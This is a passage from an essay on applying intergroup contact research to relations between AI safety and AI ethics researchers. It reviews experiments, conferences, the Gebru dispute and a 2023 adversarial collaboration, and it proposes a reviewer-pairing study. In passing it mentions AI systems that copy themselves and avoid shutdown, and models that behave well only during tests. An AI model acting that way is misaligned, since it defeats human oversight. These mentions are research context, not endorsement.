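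She recruited 42 amateur Christian teams in two cities for two-month leagues and gave each team three extra players, randomly assigning Muslims to some teams and Christians to others. The Muslim and Christian newcomers were equally skilled and played about the same number of minutes. The leagues largely met Allport's conditions, since teammates had to cooperate to win, played as equals and had the support of local Christian leaders. All the Muslim players had also fled ISIS, and they made up only about a quarter of each mixed squad, so that the Christians would feel comfortable.

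Christians with Muslim teammates were 13 percentage points more likely to say they would accept a place on a mixed team the next season and 26 points more likely to vote for a Muslim to win a sportsmanship prize. Six months after the leagues ended, they were 49 points more likely to be training with Muslims at least once a week, a very large effect by the standards of this research.

Mousa found almost no effects outside football. She invited all the players to a mixed dinner, gave them an $8 voucher for a restaurant in Mosul, and let them donate a dollar either to a Christian organisation or to one that served both religions. Having Muslim teammates made no detectable difference to any of these choices. It also did not make Christians more comfortable with Muslim neighbours or less inclined to blame Muslim civilians for Christians' suffering. Christians with Muslim teammates did score 0.43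 standard deviations higher on a two-question measure of national unity, mainly because they agreed more strongly that Iraq's ethnic and religious divisions are arbitrary.

Players could not vote for a teammate to win the prize, so the goodwill did extend a little beyond the team, but it does not seem to have extended beyond the league. Mousa points out that the comparison isn't quite fair, since voting takes no effort, while the restaurant was a 40-minute drive away in a city with terrible associations. A Christian might have thought better of Muslims in general and still not wanted to eat there.

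Players on mixed teams that reached the final became more tolerant of Muslim strangers. This fits Worchel's finding that joint success improves relations between former rivals. But Mousa could not assign success at random, and teams that got on well may have won more often.

### Cricket in India

Mousa's experiment compared having Muslim teammates with not having them. *Types of Contact* (Lowe 2020) also compared contact between teammates with contact between opponents. Lowe randomly assigned Indian men to single-caste or mixed-caste cricket teams, then randomly assigned each team's opponents. Some men therefore had a lot of contact with other castes as teammates, while others had it mainly as opponents.

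Playing on the same side had strong positive effects. When participants later chose players for a future match, those whose teammates were all from other castes picked about 50% more men from other castes. They also traded with and befriended more men from other castes who had not been on their team, but those effects were weaker, and Lowe found no sign that they reached beyond the village. Playing against other castes seems to have made relations worse, but the estimate was imprecise and he had not planned that comparison in advance.

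He also paid some players according to their team's performance and others according to their own, and individual pay gave teammates a reason to compete with each other. The type of pay made little difference to the benefits of playing together. Two researchers who want their joint project to succeed may be able to tolerate some rivalry over who gets the credit.

In the experiments in Lowe's review that measured both, the effect of contact on attitudes and behaviour towards the outgroup as a whole was 0.14 to 0.2 standard deviations smaller than its effect on relations that included the people participants had met. One possible reason is that people treat a likeable outgroup member as an exception. For example, a safety researcher who enjoys working with an ethics researcher may decide that this colleague is "not like the others".

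In another Indian experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues had Hindus work with the same Muslim for six days or with a different one each day. Working with one person created stronger social and economic ties, but only those who met several people changed their beliefs about Muslims in general. Neither arrangement changed how they behaved towards Muslims outside the experiment. A programme may therefore have to choose between building a few friendships and correcting a stereotype.

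### Conversations between Democrats and Republicans

Most people are born into a caste or religion. Political parties are a closer comparison for AI safety and AI ethics, because people join parties largely for what they believe.

Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, paired American strangers from opposing parties for video calls. In their first experiment, 478 people talked for about 12 minutes about what a perfect day would be like. The researchers told only some of them that their partner belonged to the other party, so the experiment measured the effect of knowing this.

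Those who knew rated the other party's voters 9 degrees warmer on a thermometer scale (0.34 standard deviations), enough to reverse more than two decades of growing dislike between the parties. They were also more likely to think that the other side respected them. Three months later, both effects had vanished.

A second experiment, with 338 people, varied the topic. Talking about a perfect day again increased warmth, by 0.41 standard deviations. Warmth did not change significantly when people explained what they liked about their own party or disliked about the other. People who explained their own party's strengths felt less listened to. Those who discussed the other party's flaws thought it more important afterward to talk across party lines, perhaps because many partisans readily admit their own party's faults.

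Reduced anxiety does not appear to explain why the successful conversations worked. Santoro and Broockman found no evidence that participants felt less anxious during them, and only weak evidence that participants came to see the other party as more similar to their own.

Liking the other party's voters more also did not make participants more willing to support bipartisan laws or to vote against a candidate of their own party who broke democratic norms. Similarly, an ethics researcher could enjoy chatting with a safety researcher about hiking and feel warmer towards the whole field for a week, yet be no more willing to sign its letters or collaborate on its papers.

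Other experiments found more favorable results for conversations about politics. Rossiter and Carlson had Democrats and Republicans exchange text messages about the 2020 election just after Joe Biden's inauguration, when Republicans had good reason to feel threatened. Three days later, the conversation had reduced animosity by 0.36 standard deviations compared with writing an essay alone on the same subject, and the effect held for both parties. Levendusky and Stecula (2021), in *We Need to Talk*, also argue for discussing politics across party lines. Their participants discussed an article on how much the two parties have in common, and the improvement lasted at least a week.

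The difference may be that Santoro and Broockman's political prompts invited participants to defend a side, whereas Levendusky and Stecula gave theirs something to agree about. In a further experiment, 1,983 Americans talked to a chatbot that claimed to support one of the two parties. The conversations worked when the chatbot supported the other party but agreed with the participant on the issue, or supported the participant's party but disagreed on the issue. An ethics researcher might be similarly surprised to hear a safety researcher criticise AI companies' treatment of data workers.

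It is also uncertain how long the effects last. CIVICA's *Bridging the divide* describes an experiment in which hostility was still lower three months after a single conversation with a supporter of the other side. Participants had expected such conversations to be uncomfortable, but enjoyed them as much as conversations with their own side.

These effects are several times the average in Lowe's review. Online experiments in that review had effects about 0.25 standard deviations larger than in-person ones, but six of the seven online experiments involved supporters of opposing parties. It is therefore hard to tell whether the effects are larger because talking online helps, because dislike of political opponents is unusually easy to reduce, or because people answering a questionnaire straight after a chat say what they think the researchers want to hear.

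### When contact goes badly

Experimenters try to arrange pleasant encounters, but ordinary contact includes insults and misunderstandings. In *Negativity Bias in Intergroup Contact*, Paolini, Gibbs and colleagues (2024) combined the evidence and found that bad contact worsens attitudes more than good contact improves them. The imbalance was greatest among people who were both able and motivated to avoid the other group. According to Medical Xpress (2024), it was smaller when people could not easily opt out or when they wanted to take part.

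This is a problem for AI researchers, who can nearly always opt out of contact. After one unpleasant exchange with a member of the other community, a researcher can stop talking to its members and miss the better conversations that might have changed her mind. People who volunteer for a joint project are less likely to withdraw, but they are probably also the people who needed the project least.

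Some evidence suggests that bad contact affects attitudes more than good contact, but other evidence suggests the opposite. In the three experiments in *Differential effects of positive versus negative contact*, students did a cooperative task with someone posing as a member of another student group, who gave them feedback. Making friendly feedback friendlier affected their attitudes more than making unfriendly feedback worse. A survey of 2,994 white and Asian Britons had similar results. A very good experience may therefore offset a bad one, while a merely polite meeting may do little to improve attitudes.

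Even well-organised contact can do harm. Mousa, Naumann and Scacco (2025) studied Lebanese and Syrian adolescents in a 12-week support programme and found that mixing the classes had adverse effects on the Lebanese, the dominant group. In an earlier version of the study, which Lowe describes, participants in mixed classes expressed less prejudice but were five percentage points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture. The team's evidence is consistent with two possible explanations, bad experiences and a feeling among the Lebanese that their status was under threat. Lessons in empathy did modestly better than contact.

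More contact is not always better. At youth camps in West Bengal, Hindu boys whose teams were half Muslim were less willing afterwards to play with an unfamiliar Muslim than those whose teams were one-fifth Muslim. But boys who went to the camps had better relations with people of the other religion than boys who stayed at home, and they still had their new friendships a year later.

In both studies the dominant group reacted badly. It is unclear which AI community has the higher status, and therefore which would be more likely to react this way. Where one group is disadvantaged, friendlier relations may also weaken its demands for change.

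### What to expect from a programme for researchers

A project like the hospital assessment should improve relations more if the safety researcher and the ethics researcher work on the same team than if they bid against each other for the contract. This prediction has the best support, although it rests heavily on one cricket experiment and on older work such as Sherif's. The two researchers will probably like each other more, but it is much less certain that either will think better of the other's field. A programme meant to achieve this should introduce each of them to several people from the other field.

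A programme might also affect people who never take part in it. In Nigeria, Mercy Corps ran an 18-month scheme of mixed committees, public forums and mediation in ten communities where farmers and herders were in conflict. Attitudes improved compared with those in five communities without the scheme, even though most residents had no direct role in it. Seeing respected colleagues work with the other side could have a similar effect on researchers. However, because the scheme combined several measures, the improvement can't be credited to contact alone.

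Testing any of this on the AI communities would be difficult. A simple experiment would need about 4,900 people, half of them with contact and half without, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.08 standard deviations. Roytburg and Miller's network has only 4,564 core authors. Detecting an effect as large as the one Santoro and Broockman found would require only about 270 people. A feasible experiment could therefore show whether researchers respond to contact as strongly as American partisans do, but would probably miss an effect of the usual size.

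## Shared workplaces, conferences and structured debates

Nobody seems to have run a contact experiment on AI safety and AI ethics researchers, but some of these researchers already meet. They may work for the same company or government institute, or go to the same conferences. Forecasting researchers have also paid people who disagree about AI to argue with each other for weeks.

The table scores six cases on Allport's conditions. The scores are judgements based on public accounts, since nobody has asked the participants how equal or cooperative they felt.

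| Case | Equal status | Common goals | Cooperation | Support from authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google in 2020, ethics researchers and managers | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Anthropic's societal impacts work | Unclear | Yes | Yes, on some papers | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute since 2025 | Doubtful | Partly | Unclear | Less for ethics subjects |
| FAccT and AIES | No, ethics researchers are the hosts | Partly | Little | Yes |
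| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI | Partly | Partly | Little sign of it | Yes |
| Adversarial collaboration on AI risk, 2023 | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The adversarial collaboration comes closest to Allport's ideal. But its participants were sceptics and worriers about AI catastrophe, not ethics and safety researchers.

### Google's break with Timnit Gebru

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a team at Google that studied AI ethics. With Emily Bender and others, they wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which criticised the kind of large language model Google was building. A manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names.

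Gebru says she asked who had objected and why, and told Google that if it would not meet her conditions, they could agree on a date for her to leave. Google ended her employment at once, which she considers a dismissal. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that Google had accepted her resignation. He said she had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before its deadline, although the rules required two weeks, and that the paper ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Members of her team replied that managers did not normally enforce the two-week rule. Google also objected to an email in which she had told colleagues that their work on diversity was making no difference.

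The two accounts differ on whether Gebru resigned and whether the paper was good enough. In both, managers decided whether employees could put their names on the paper, and Gebru did not know who her critics were, so the parties were far from equal in status.

This dispute was between ethics researchers and managers, so it is not evidence of how ethics and safety researchers get on. It is still relevant because any contact between the two groups at a company takes place under managers with the same powers.

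Google dismissed Mitchell the following February, saying she had taken confidential files out of the company. Two of the four people who answered the pause letter in 2023 had therefore left Google on bad terms. If companies lose their most critical ethics researchers, those who remain will probably get on better with their colleagues, even if nobody's attitude has changed.

### Mixed teams in companies and governments

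Companies and governments now employ people who study social harms alongside people who study loss of control. Anthropic, for example, has a societal impacts team. In a 2023 paper, Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic, including co-founder Jared Kaplan, asked a model to decide hypothetical cases about matters such as loans and housing, changing only the person's age, gender and race. The model favoured some groups over others, and the researchers reduced this bias by rewording its instructions.

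People at Anthropic, a company founded over worries about safety, were cooperating on a central subject of AI ethics. But this may not count as contact between the two communities, because a researcher can study discrimination at Anthropic without ever having attended FAccT or thought of herself as an AI ethicist.

The same doubt applies to "sociotechnical safety". In 2023 Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed evaluating AI systems at three levels: what a model can do, what happens when people use it, and how its use affects society. Ethics researchers have a lot of experience with the last two. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left sociotechnical safety out of their comparison because it was unclear what the term meant in practice or how the work differed from other safety research. They suspect that calls for a sociotechnical approach have led some safety researchers to mention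 ethical concerns alongside their own without engaging deeply with the other field.

Mixed teams also depend on whoever sets their agenda. The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the institute chose societal impacts as one of its first subjects to evaluate. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Researchers there continued to study some social effects, such as how well chatbots persuade people. But a bias specialist who had joined to work with safety researchers would have learned that the government ranked her subject below theirs. Such an announcement can weaken two of Allport's conditions, equal status and support from authorities.

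Employers can limit what safety researchers say in public too. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the terms. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risks openly. Their complaint is similar enough to Gebru's that a right to publish might be a good shared goal for the two communities, and few people in either would have to change their minds about AI to support it.

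### Loyalty to the employer

People who share an employer may come to feel they are on the same side, whatever they study. If so, a company could bring its own safety and ethics researchers together while widening the gap between both groups and outside critics. A university ethics researcher who already sees a company's safety staff as allies of an opponent may see its ethics staff the same way.

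The Google case suggests that this loyalty has limits. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition supporting Gebru, and many of them evidently sided with a colleague against their managers. But signing a petition about how a company treats its staff is different from siding with outsiders who want to break up the company.

A survey could test whether employer loyalty matters by asking researchers inside and outside companies how warmly they feel towards two groups: people from the other field who work in industry, and people from either field who campaign against the industry. If it does, company researchers should be warmer than academics towards the first group and cooler towards the second. The survey could not show that working for a company had caused the difference, because people who dislike AI companies rarely apply to them.

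### Sharing a building or sharing a task

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use the term "compartmentalized coexistence" for groups that share conferences or committees but talk past each other. The groups might hold parallel sessions with no joint discussion, or sit on one panel where each states its priorities and nobody asks a difficult question. They might also split a project into fairness work for one group and alignment work for the other, with nobody examining how the two interact.

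This arrangement lets the two communities present a united front to a regulator without first settling whether AI could cause human extinction. But problems that belong to both fields can go unstudied, and one field may spend years reinventing something the other already has. In Allport's terms, the groups may have equal status and official support, but they don't cooperate.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's count of 72 "coexisting" papers doesn't show how common such meetings are. A paper had to score high on integration to qualify, yet Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe coexisting groups as having no substantive integration. The label seems to cover both papers that combine the two fields' concerns without discussing the other field's positions and venues where people from the two fields ignore each other.

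Ethics researchers built the FAccT and AIES conferences, so safety researchers attend as guests. The two fields' subjects have started to mix there. AIES published a 2025 paper by Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi on mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, which is mainly a safety speciality. Both conferences have also published work on jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. But researchers can publish a technical paper there without having a serious conversation with anyone who studies discrimination.

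General AI conferences may keep safety and ethics apart. The programme for AAAI's January 2026 meeting listed separate special tracks on AI alignment and AI for social impact on the same days, so someone interested in both might have had to choose between them. Social impact is not the same subject as ethics, however, since it includes using AI for good causes.

### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

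The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) was meant for both communities from the start, as its name suggests. It held its first conference on 6 and 7 February 2025 at the OECD's headquarters in Paris. ICT4Peace, which took part, says experts came from universities, industry, government and civil society. The second conference, held from 24 to 26 February 2026 at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris, drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety*.

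The Proceedings of IASEAI Conference for 2026 has 58 items. The papers are in alphabetical order by first author, so any stretch of the volume should give a fair idea of the mix of subjects. Judging by their titles, about six of the 25 papers on pages 369 to 723 (Li to Scher) are plainly about safety, five are about ethics, and one, by Roytburg and Miller, is about uniting the two fields. The other 13 are harder to place or belong to neither field, such as a paper on predicting foot complications in diabetic patients.

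The volume covers a wide mix of subjects. One paper proposes an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, and another compares AI companies' environmental policies with their actual impact. Few other volumes would contain both. But the two papers could be published without any cooperation between their writers, and neither title suggests an interest in the other's subject.

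Some sessions may have been just as separate. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes a 2026 panel on AI, human values and social norms. At least four of its presenters worked on AI governance or human rights, including people from the Center for AI and Digital Policy and from WITNESS, a human rights organisation. The panel was sensible, but it gave those presenters little chance to meet someone who tests models for deception. Other panels may have been more mixed.

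The clearest shared task at a conference like this is running it. Jaime Fernández Fisac, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Mark Nitzberg edited the proceedings (IASEAI, 2026). Fisac works on safe robots, Nitzberg helps run a Berkeley centre on keeping AI under human control, and Kasirzadeh is a philosopher who has worked on both safety and ethics. Editors have to agree on which papers are good enough, so they probably get better contact than people who attend three days of talks. Two of the three editors come from the safety side, which is one reason the table scores equal status as "partly".

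Nobody seems to have published a survey of how attendees at either meeting felt about the other community before and after. IASEAI therefore shows that a conference can attract work from both fields, but not that it changes attendees' attitudes.

### The forecasting tournament of 2022

Structured debates require people to do more than listen politely. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

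The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups worked together for months and had a reason to persuade each other, but neither changed the other's views much.

The blogger Scott Alexander, one of the critics, suggested that the result arose because many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI, and a couple of months of discussion, with a dozen other questions to answer, was not enough to absorb them. Others noticed that discussion within teams declined as the tournament went on. The institute designed a second project partly to test these explanations.

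### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find evidence that could settle the matter, often with a neutral moderator. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe one that ran through April and May 2023 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and 11 concerned people whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. By "existential catastrophe" they meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

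Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to spend 3 to 10 hours a week on the project for eight weeks and paid them by the hour. Most of the discussion took place on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group. They had to summarise each other's views, then look for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the longer-term danger. Moderators ran about 35 of these one-hour calls and stepped in a few times when the forum became combative.

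| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 AI safety and generalist researchers |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Satisfied with the other group | 7 of 11 | 6 of 11 |
| Dissatisfied with the other group | 1 of 11 | 3 of 11 |

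The gap narrowed by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its forecasts. It isn't clear that the debate caused even this change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians were starting to take the danger seriously. The project had no comparison group, so we can't tell how far the forecasts would have fallen without it.

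The search for cruxes did little better. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. One of the best was whether independent testers would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the disagreement between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Most of the other good cruxes mattered to only one side. Progress in alignment would change the concerned group's forecasts, while the sceptics would be moved by new lethal technologies or by AI actually seeking power.

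Another highly informative crux for each group was whether its own members would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because people expect trusted peers to change their minds only when they have learned something important. But people could also give this answer because they defer to their group. Either way, a sceptic who becomes worried may influence other sceptics more than a safety researcher would, which is how Bristow and colleagues' surprising validators are supposed to work.

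### Understanding and regard

Lack of understanding doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. In a survey after the project, both groups gave mostly recognisable, though imperfect, versions of each other's arguments. A commenter on Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the concerned group began its summary of its own case with the claim that many things have to go right for humanity to survive, and that the sceptics' version omitted this claim. Rosenberg and colleagues also judged the similarity themselves, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

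In the discussions, the "sceptics" and the "concerned" did agree on more than their labels suggest. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (90% for the sceptics, 88% for the concerned). When asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a collapse in human wellbeing, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the concerned 40%. Several sceptics said that even a 1% risk was far too high. Ethics and safety researchers might find similar common ground if asked about a broader range of harms than extinction.

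Whether the participants came to like each other more is unknown, because nobody measured their feelings at the start. At the end, 13 of the 22 were satisfied with the other group. One sceptic, writing out the best case for the other side, had his imaginary opponent complain of the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness". He evidently thought the concerned group had a low opinion of his group, even after two months with moderators who encouraged them to get along.

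The two groups' status in the project was also not quite equal. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded it, suggested some of the concerned participants and recommended the readings on AI risk that the sceptics had to complete in preparation. Most of the sceptics also attended question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. The concerned group had no comparable course in scepticism, so part of the programme put only the sceptics in the position of learners.

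### What became of the forecasts

The participants made these forecasts before most of today's AI systems existed, and their views may have changed a good deal since. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

The experts were closer on that question, but overall the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found this when it followed up 38 of the tournament's questions, on AI and other risks, that had been resolved by mid-2025. Neither group therefore has a track record that justifies asking the other to defer to it. Most of the questions in the 2023 project won't be resolved until 2030, and even if one group is clearly more accurate then, it might not be the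 better judge of what happens by 2100.

In hindsight, the Forecasting Research Institute wondered whether a smaller number of people who work especially well together would make more progress, or whether participants should spend more time together in person. Closer contact might well improve their relations, but it is less clear that it would bring their forecasts together, because the groups started from different assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, while the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others.

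### Adversarial collaborations in other sciences

Scientists who have tried adversarial collaboration elsewhere mostly speak well of it. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 projects. When asked about conflict, the scholars most often said there had been none. Twenty-seven would take part in another project, though nine of those had reservations.

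Changes of mind were less common. About 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and the rest said it was complicated. Nobody reported that the results favoured the opponent's theory over their own, and five thought their opponent should have changed their views more.

Isch and colleagues wrote to 87 people, but nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied, so the sample is biased toward favorable accounts. They also relied on participants' memories, and recommend that future studies survey people before and after they collaborate. Philip Tetlock, a co-author, also helped run the forecasting project and has long promoted the method.

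Opponents can move closer to agreement when a quick experiment bears on their dispute. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues brought together two camps of psychologists, whose confidence in their rival hypotheses converged after joint experiments. The dispute over extinction risk from AI is less suited to joint experiments because nobody can run the decisive test. Safety and ethics researchers would probably do better to test a narrower question, such as whether a method that makes a model refuse dangerous requests also makes it refuse harmless ones from particular groups of people.

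### Who turns up

People who come to mixed meetings were probably already friendlier to the other side, like those who write papers or campaign with it. IASEAI's 2025 conference was by invitation only, and Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* says that applicants had to send a statement of interest or a proposed talk. An ethics researcher who thinks AI safety is a dangerous ideology was unlikely to send either. Rosenberg and colleagues deliberately chose participants who seemed collaborative, and the most common advice from the scholars in Isch and colleagues' study was to choose an opponent carefully.

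That is good advice for finishing a project, but it makes successful projects a poor guide to what would happen if more typical members of each community had to take part. Roytburg and Miller found that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields. If the same few authors also fill the mixed conferences, they may mostly bring together people who would have worked together anyway.

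Self-selection doesn't make the meetings useless. Friendly researchers still need somewhere to find each other, and hostile colleagues may notice what they produce.

### Random pairs of reviewers

Organisers could use peer review to reach researchers who would never volunteer for a bridging project, since some large machine learning conferences already require authors to review other people's papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list shared standards for peer review among the arrangements that might bring the two communities together, but leave open whether they would work.

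Suppose a conference recruits 400 reviewers, half from each field. It asks them beforehand which field they identify with, since many authors have used the vocabulary of both, and how warmly they feel towards each. It then assigns them to pairs at random:

| Type of pair | Pairs | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| One safety, one ethics researcher | 100 | 200 |
| Two safety researchers | 50 | 100 |
| Two ethics researchers | 50 | 100 |

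Each pair reads the same three papers, discusses them by video and writes one joint report on each, which both must approve. This gives them equal status, a common goal and a reason to cooperate, and the conference's chairs support the arrangement. Because every reviewer has a partner, any difference between mixed and same-field pairs should come from the partner's field rather than from the experience of reviewing with someone else.

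Papers about what evidence a safety claim needs would suit joint review, because reviewers from both fields could judge them as equals. Among the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed as bridging, coexisting or confrontational, about three-quarters from each field dealt with this subject. Ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks lack any definition of what they are supposed to measure. In safety research, Levinstein and Herrmann found that a tool for detecting whether a model represents a sentence as true may instead detect something else, such as whether the sentence contains a "not".

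Papers on making models robust to attack would be a worse choice, because hardly any ethics researchers work on that. Papers on whose values an AI system should follow would be riskier, because the subject brings the fields together but also causes conflict between them. About 31% of both the bridging and the confrontational papers dealt with moral reasoning of this kind, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones.

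The organisers would survey everyone again a week after the reviews and six months later. They should ask separately about the partner and the partner's field, since contact often improves attitudes towards the partner but not the field. They should also invite participants to do something that takes time, such as reviewing for the other field's conference next year. After two or three years, the organisers could check publication records to see whether people from mixed pairs had written more papers with researchers from the other field, excluding their original partner.

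With 400 people and no earlier survey, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.28 standard deviations. Surveying people beforehand would remove a lot of the noise. If answers before and after correlate at 0.7, which is plausible for attitudes of this kind, the detectable effect falls to about 0.20, still well above Lowe's average for contact experiments. Because partners influence each other's answers, the experiment would need somewhat more people than these figures imply. IASEAI's conference is probably too small to supply enough reviewers in one year, so it would have to combine several years or share the experiment with a larger conference.

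A funder could run a similar experiment with co-authors by inviting researchers to apply for small grants, then randomly giving half of them a partner from the other field and half a partner from their own. This would be a better test of whether contact leads to integrated research, because the pairs would work together for months. But it would involve fewer people, all of them willing to risk an unfamiliar partner, and some pairs would quarrel and give up. The funder would have to keep surveying those pairs, because leaving them out would make the experiment look more successful than it was.

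## One common identity or two cooperating groups

If joint reviewing or joint grants brought AI safety and AI ethics researchers closer, they might come to see themselves as one field or remain two fields on good terms. Psychologists disagree about which arrangement lasts. Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio favour a shared identity, while Miles Hewstone and Rupert Brown want groups to keep their separate identities. Later work suggests that groups can also come into conflict over a shared identity.

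### Six students at one table

Gaertner and Dovidio's common ingroup identity model is based on the finding that people treat members of their own group especially well. If so, one way to get people to treat outsiders better is to get members of both groups to see themselves as one larger group, which psychologists call recategorization.

Gaertner, Mann and colleagues (1989), in *Reducing Intergroup Bias*, tested the idea on 360 students at the University of Delaware. Each session began with two groups of three in separate rooms. The students imagined that their plane had crashed in the Minnesota woods in January, and ranked ten items from the wreck, such as a gun and a can of shortening, by how useful they would be for survival. Each group chose a name and agreed on a ranking.

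The six students then met in one of three ways. In the one-group sessions, they sat in alternating seats around a table, chose a new group name and agreed on a joint ranking. They could qualify for a $10 lottery by beating another group of six supposedly meeting elsewhere on campus. In the two-group sessions, they sat on opposite sides of the table, kept their group names, explained their rankings to each other and competed for the lottery. In the separate-individuals sessions, each student took a nickname, sat at a separate table and competed with everyone else.

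Afterwards the students rated one another from 1 to 7 on how likeable, honest, cooperative and valuable they had been, and chose a leader for a real emergency. The table shows the average ratings and the share of students who chose a leader from their own original group, excluding those who voted for themselves. Without favouritism that share would be 40%, since two of the other five students came from the voter's group.

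| Type of session | Rating of own original group | Rating of other original group | Gap | Chose a leader from own group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 5.71 | 5.54 | 0.17 | 37% |
| Two groups | 5.80 | 5.31 | 0.49 | 53% |
| Separate individuals | 5.39 | 5.12 | 0.27 | 54% |

Students who felt like one group favored their own companions less, mainly because they thought better of the people from the other room. Feeling like separate individuals also reduced this favoritism, but mainly because students thought less of their own companions, and it did not reduce the bias in their voting.

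The one-group students had also cooperated, and they heard that they had won before they rated anyone. Gaertner and colleagues acknowledge that either could explain the result, but they argue that good news should have raised ratings of both original groups, and it raised only one. In an earlier experiment they varied only the seating, and mixed seating reduced bias in the leadership votes. They also report that Worchel's cooperating groups showed more bias when they wore different-coloured coats than when their coats matched. So a common identity probably has a modest effect of its own.

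On one account, the shared tasks at Robbers Cave worked because pulling the truck made the boys feel like one group. Sherif had thought that cooperation eventually produces a common identity. If the identity can come first, organisers who cannot find a common task for safety and ethics researchers could at least give them a common name and hope that cooperation follows.

But the students' groups were less than an hour old. Nobody loses much by giving up a name they invented that afternoon.

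### Keeping two groups

Hewstone and Brown argued in 1986 that members of two groups should meet openly as members of those groups. Wenzel, Mummendey and Waldzus (2007), in *Superordinate identities and intergroup conflict*, summarise the reasons. People attached to a group may resist losing it by insisting even more on how the groups differ. And if two people stop thinking of each other as group members, their good experience will not change what they think of the groups. For example, an ethics researcher who comes to see a safety researcher as just a pleasant computer scientist will not think any better of safety researchers in general.

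In Hewstone and Brown's model, each group admits that the other is better at some things. Safety researchers might concede that ethics researchers know more about how employers and police misuse software, and ethics researchers might concede that safety researchers are better at catching models that behave well only during tests. Both fields keep their pride because each recognizes the other's contribution. Giving each group its own job in a joint campaign follows the same principle.

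The weak point is how groups come to this mutual admiration. Brown and Hewstone acknowledged in 2005 that their research had mostly tested whether keeping the groups visible helps, and had made little progress on the admiration. It is also easy to credit others with strengths one considers unimportant. A safety researcher can grant that ethics researchers know more history while believing that history has little to do with controlling AI.

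Hornsey and Hogg (2000), in *Subgroup Relations*, compared the two approaches with 178 university students who studied either humanities or mathematics and science. The students worked on a decision-making task without interacting. Hornsey and Hogg separately varied whether the task drew attention to the students' shared identity as university students and to their subject area. Bias was lowest when both identities were prominent and highest when only the shared one was. Bias followed the same pattern in a second experiment with 135 students.

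Students who thought only about what they shared were the most biased, although on a simple reading of the common ingroup model they should have been the least. This is probably because people care more about a subject they have chosen to study than about a group of three with a made-up name. AI researchers have usually put years into their field, so they should react more like Hornsey and Hogg's students than like Gaertner's. They won't all react alike, though. Stone and Crisp (2007) note that the effect of a common identity may depend on how strongly people identify with their subgroup. A new joint name might therefore please researchers who never identified strongly with either side but annoy those who argue the most.

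Gaertner and Dovidio's common ingroup model allows people to keep their original group identities within a shared one, which psychologists call a dual identity. Dovidio, Gaertner and Shnabel include "two subgroups within one group" among the ways people can see themselves, and the 1989 paper gives the example of a family, whose members don't stop being parents and children. The practical difference from Hewstone and Brown's approach is therefore fairly small, since both would let researchers keep calling themselves safety or ethics researchers.

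### Whose traits become the standard

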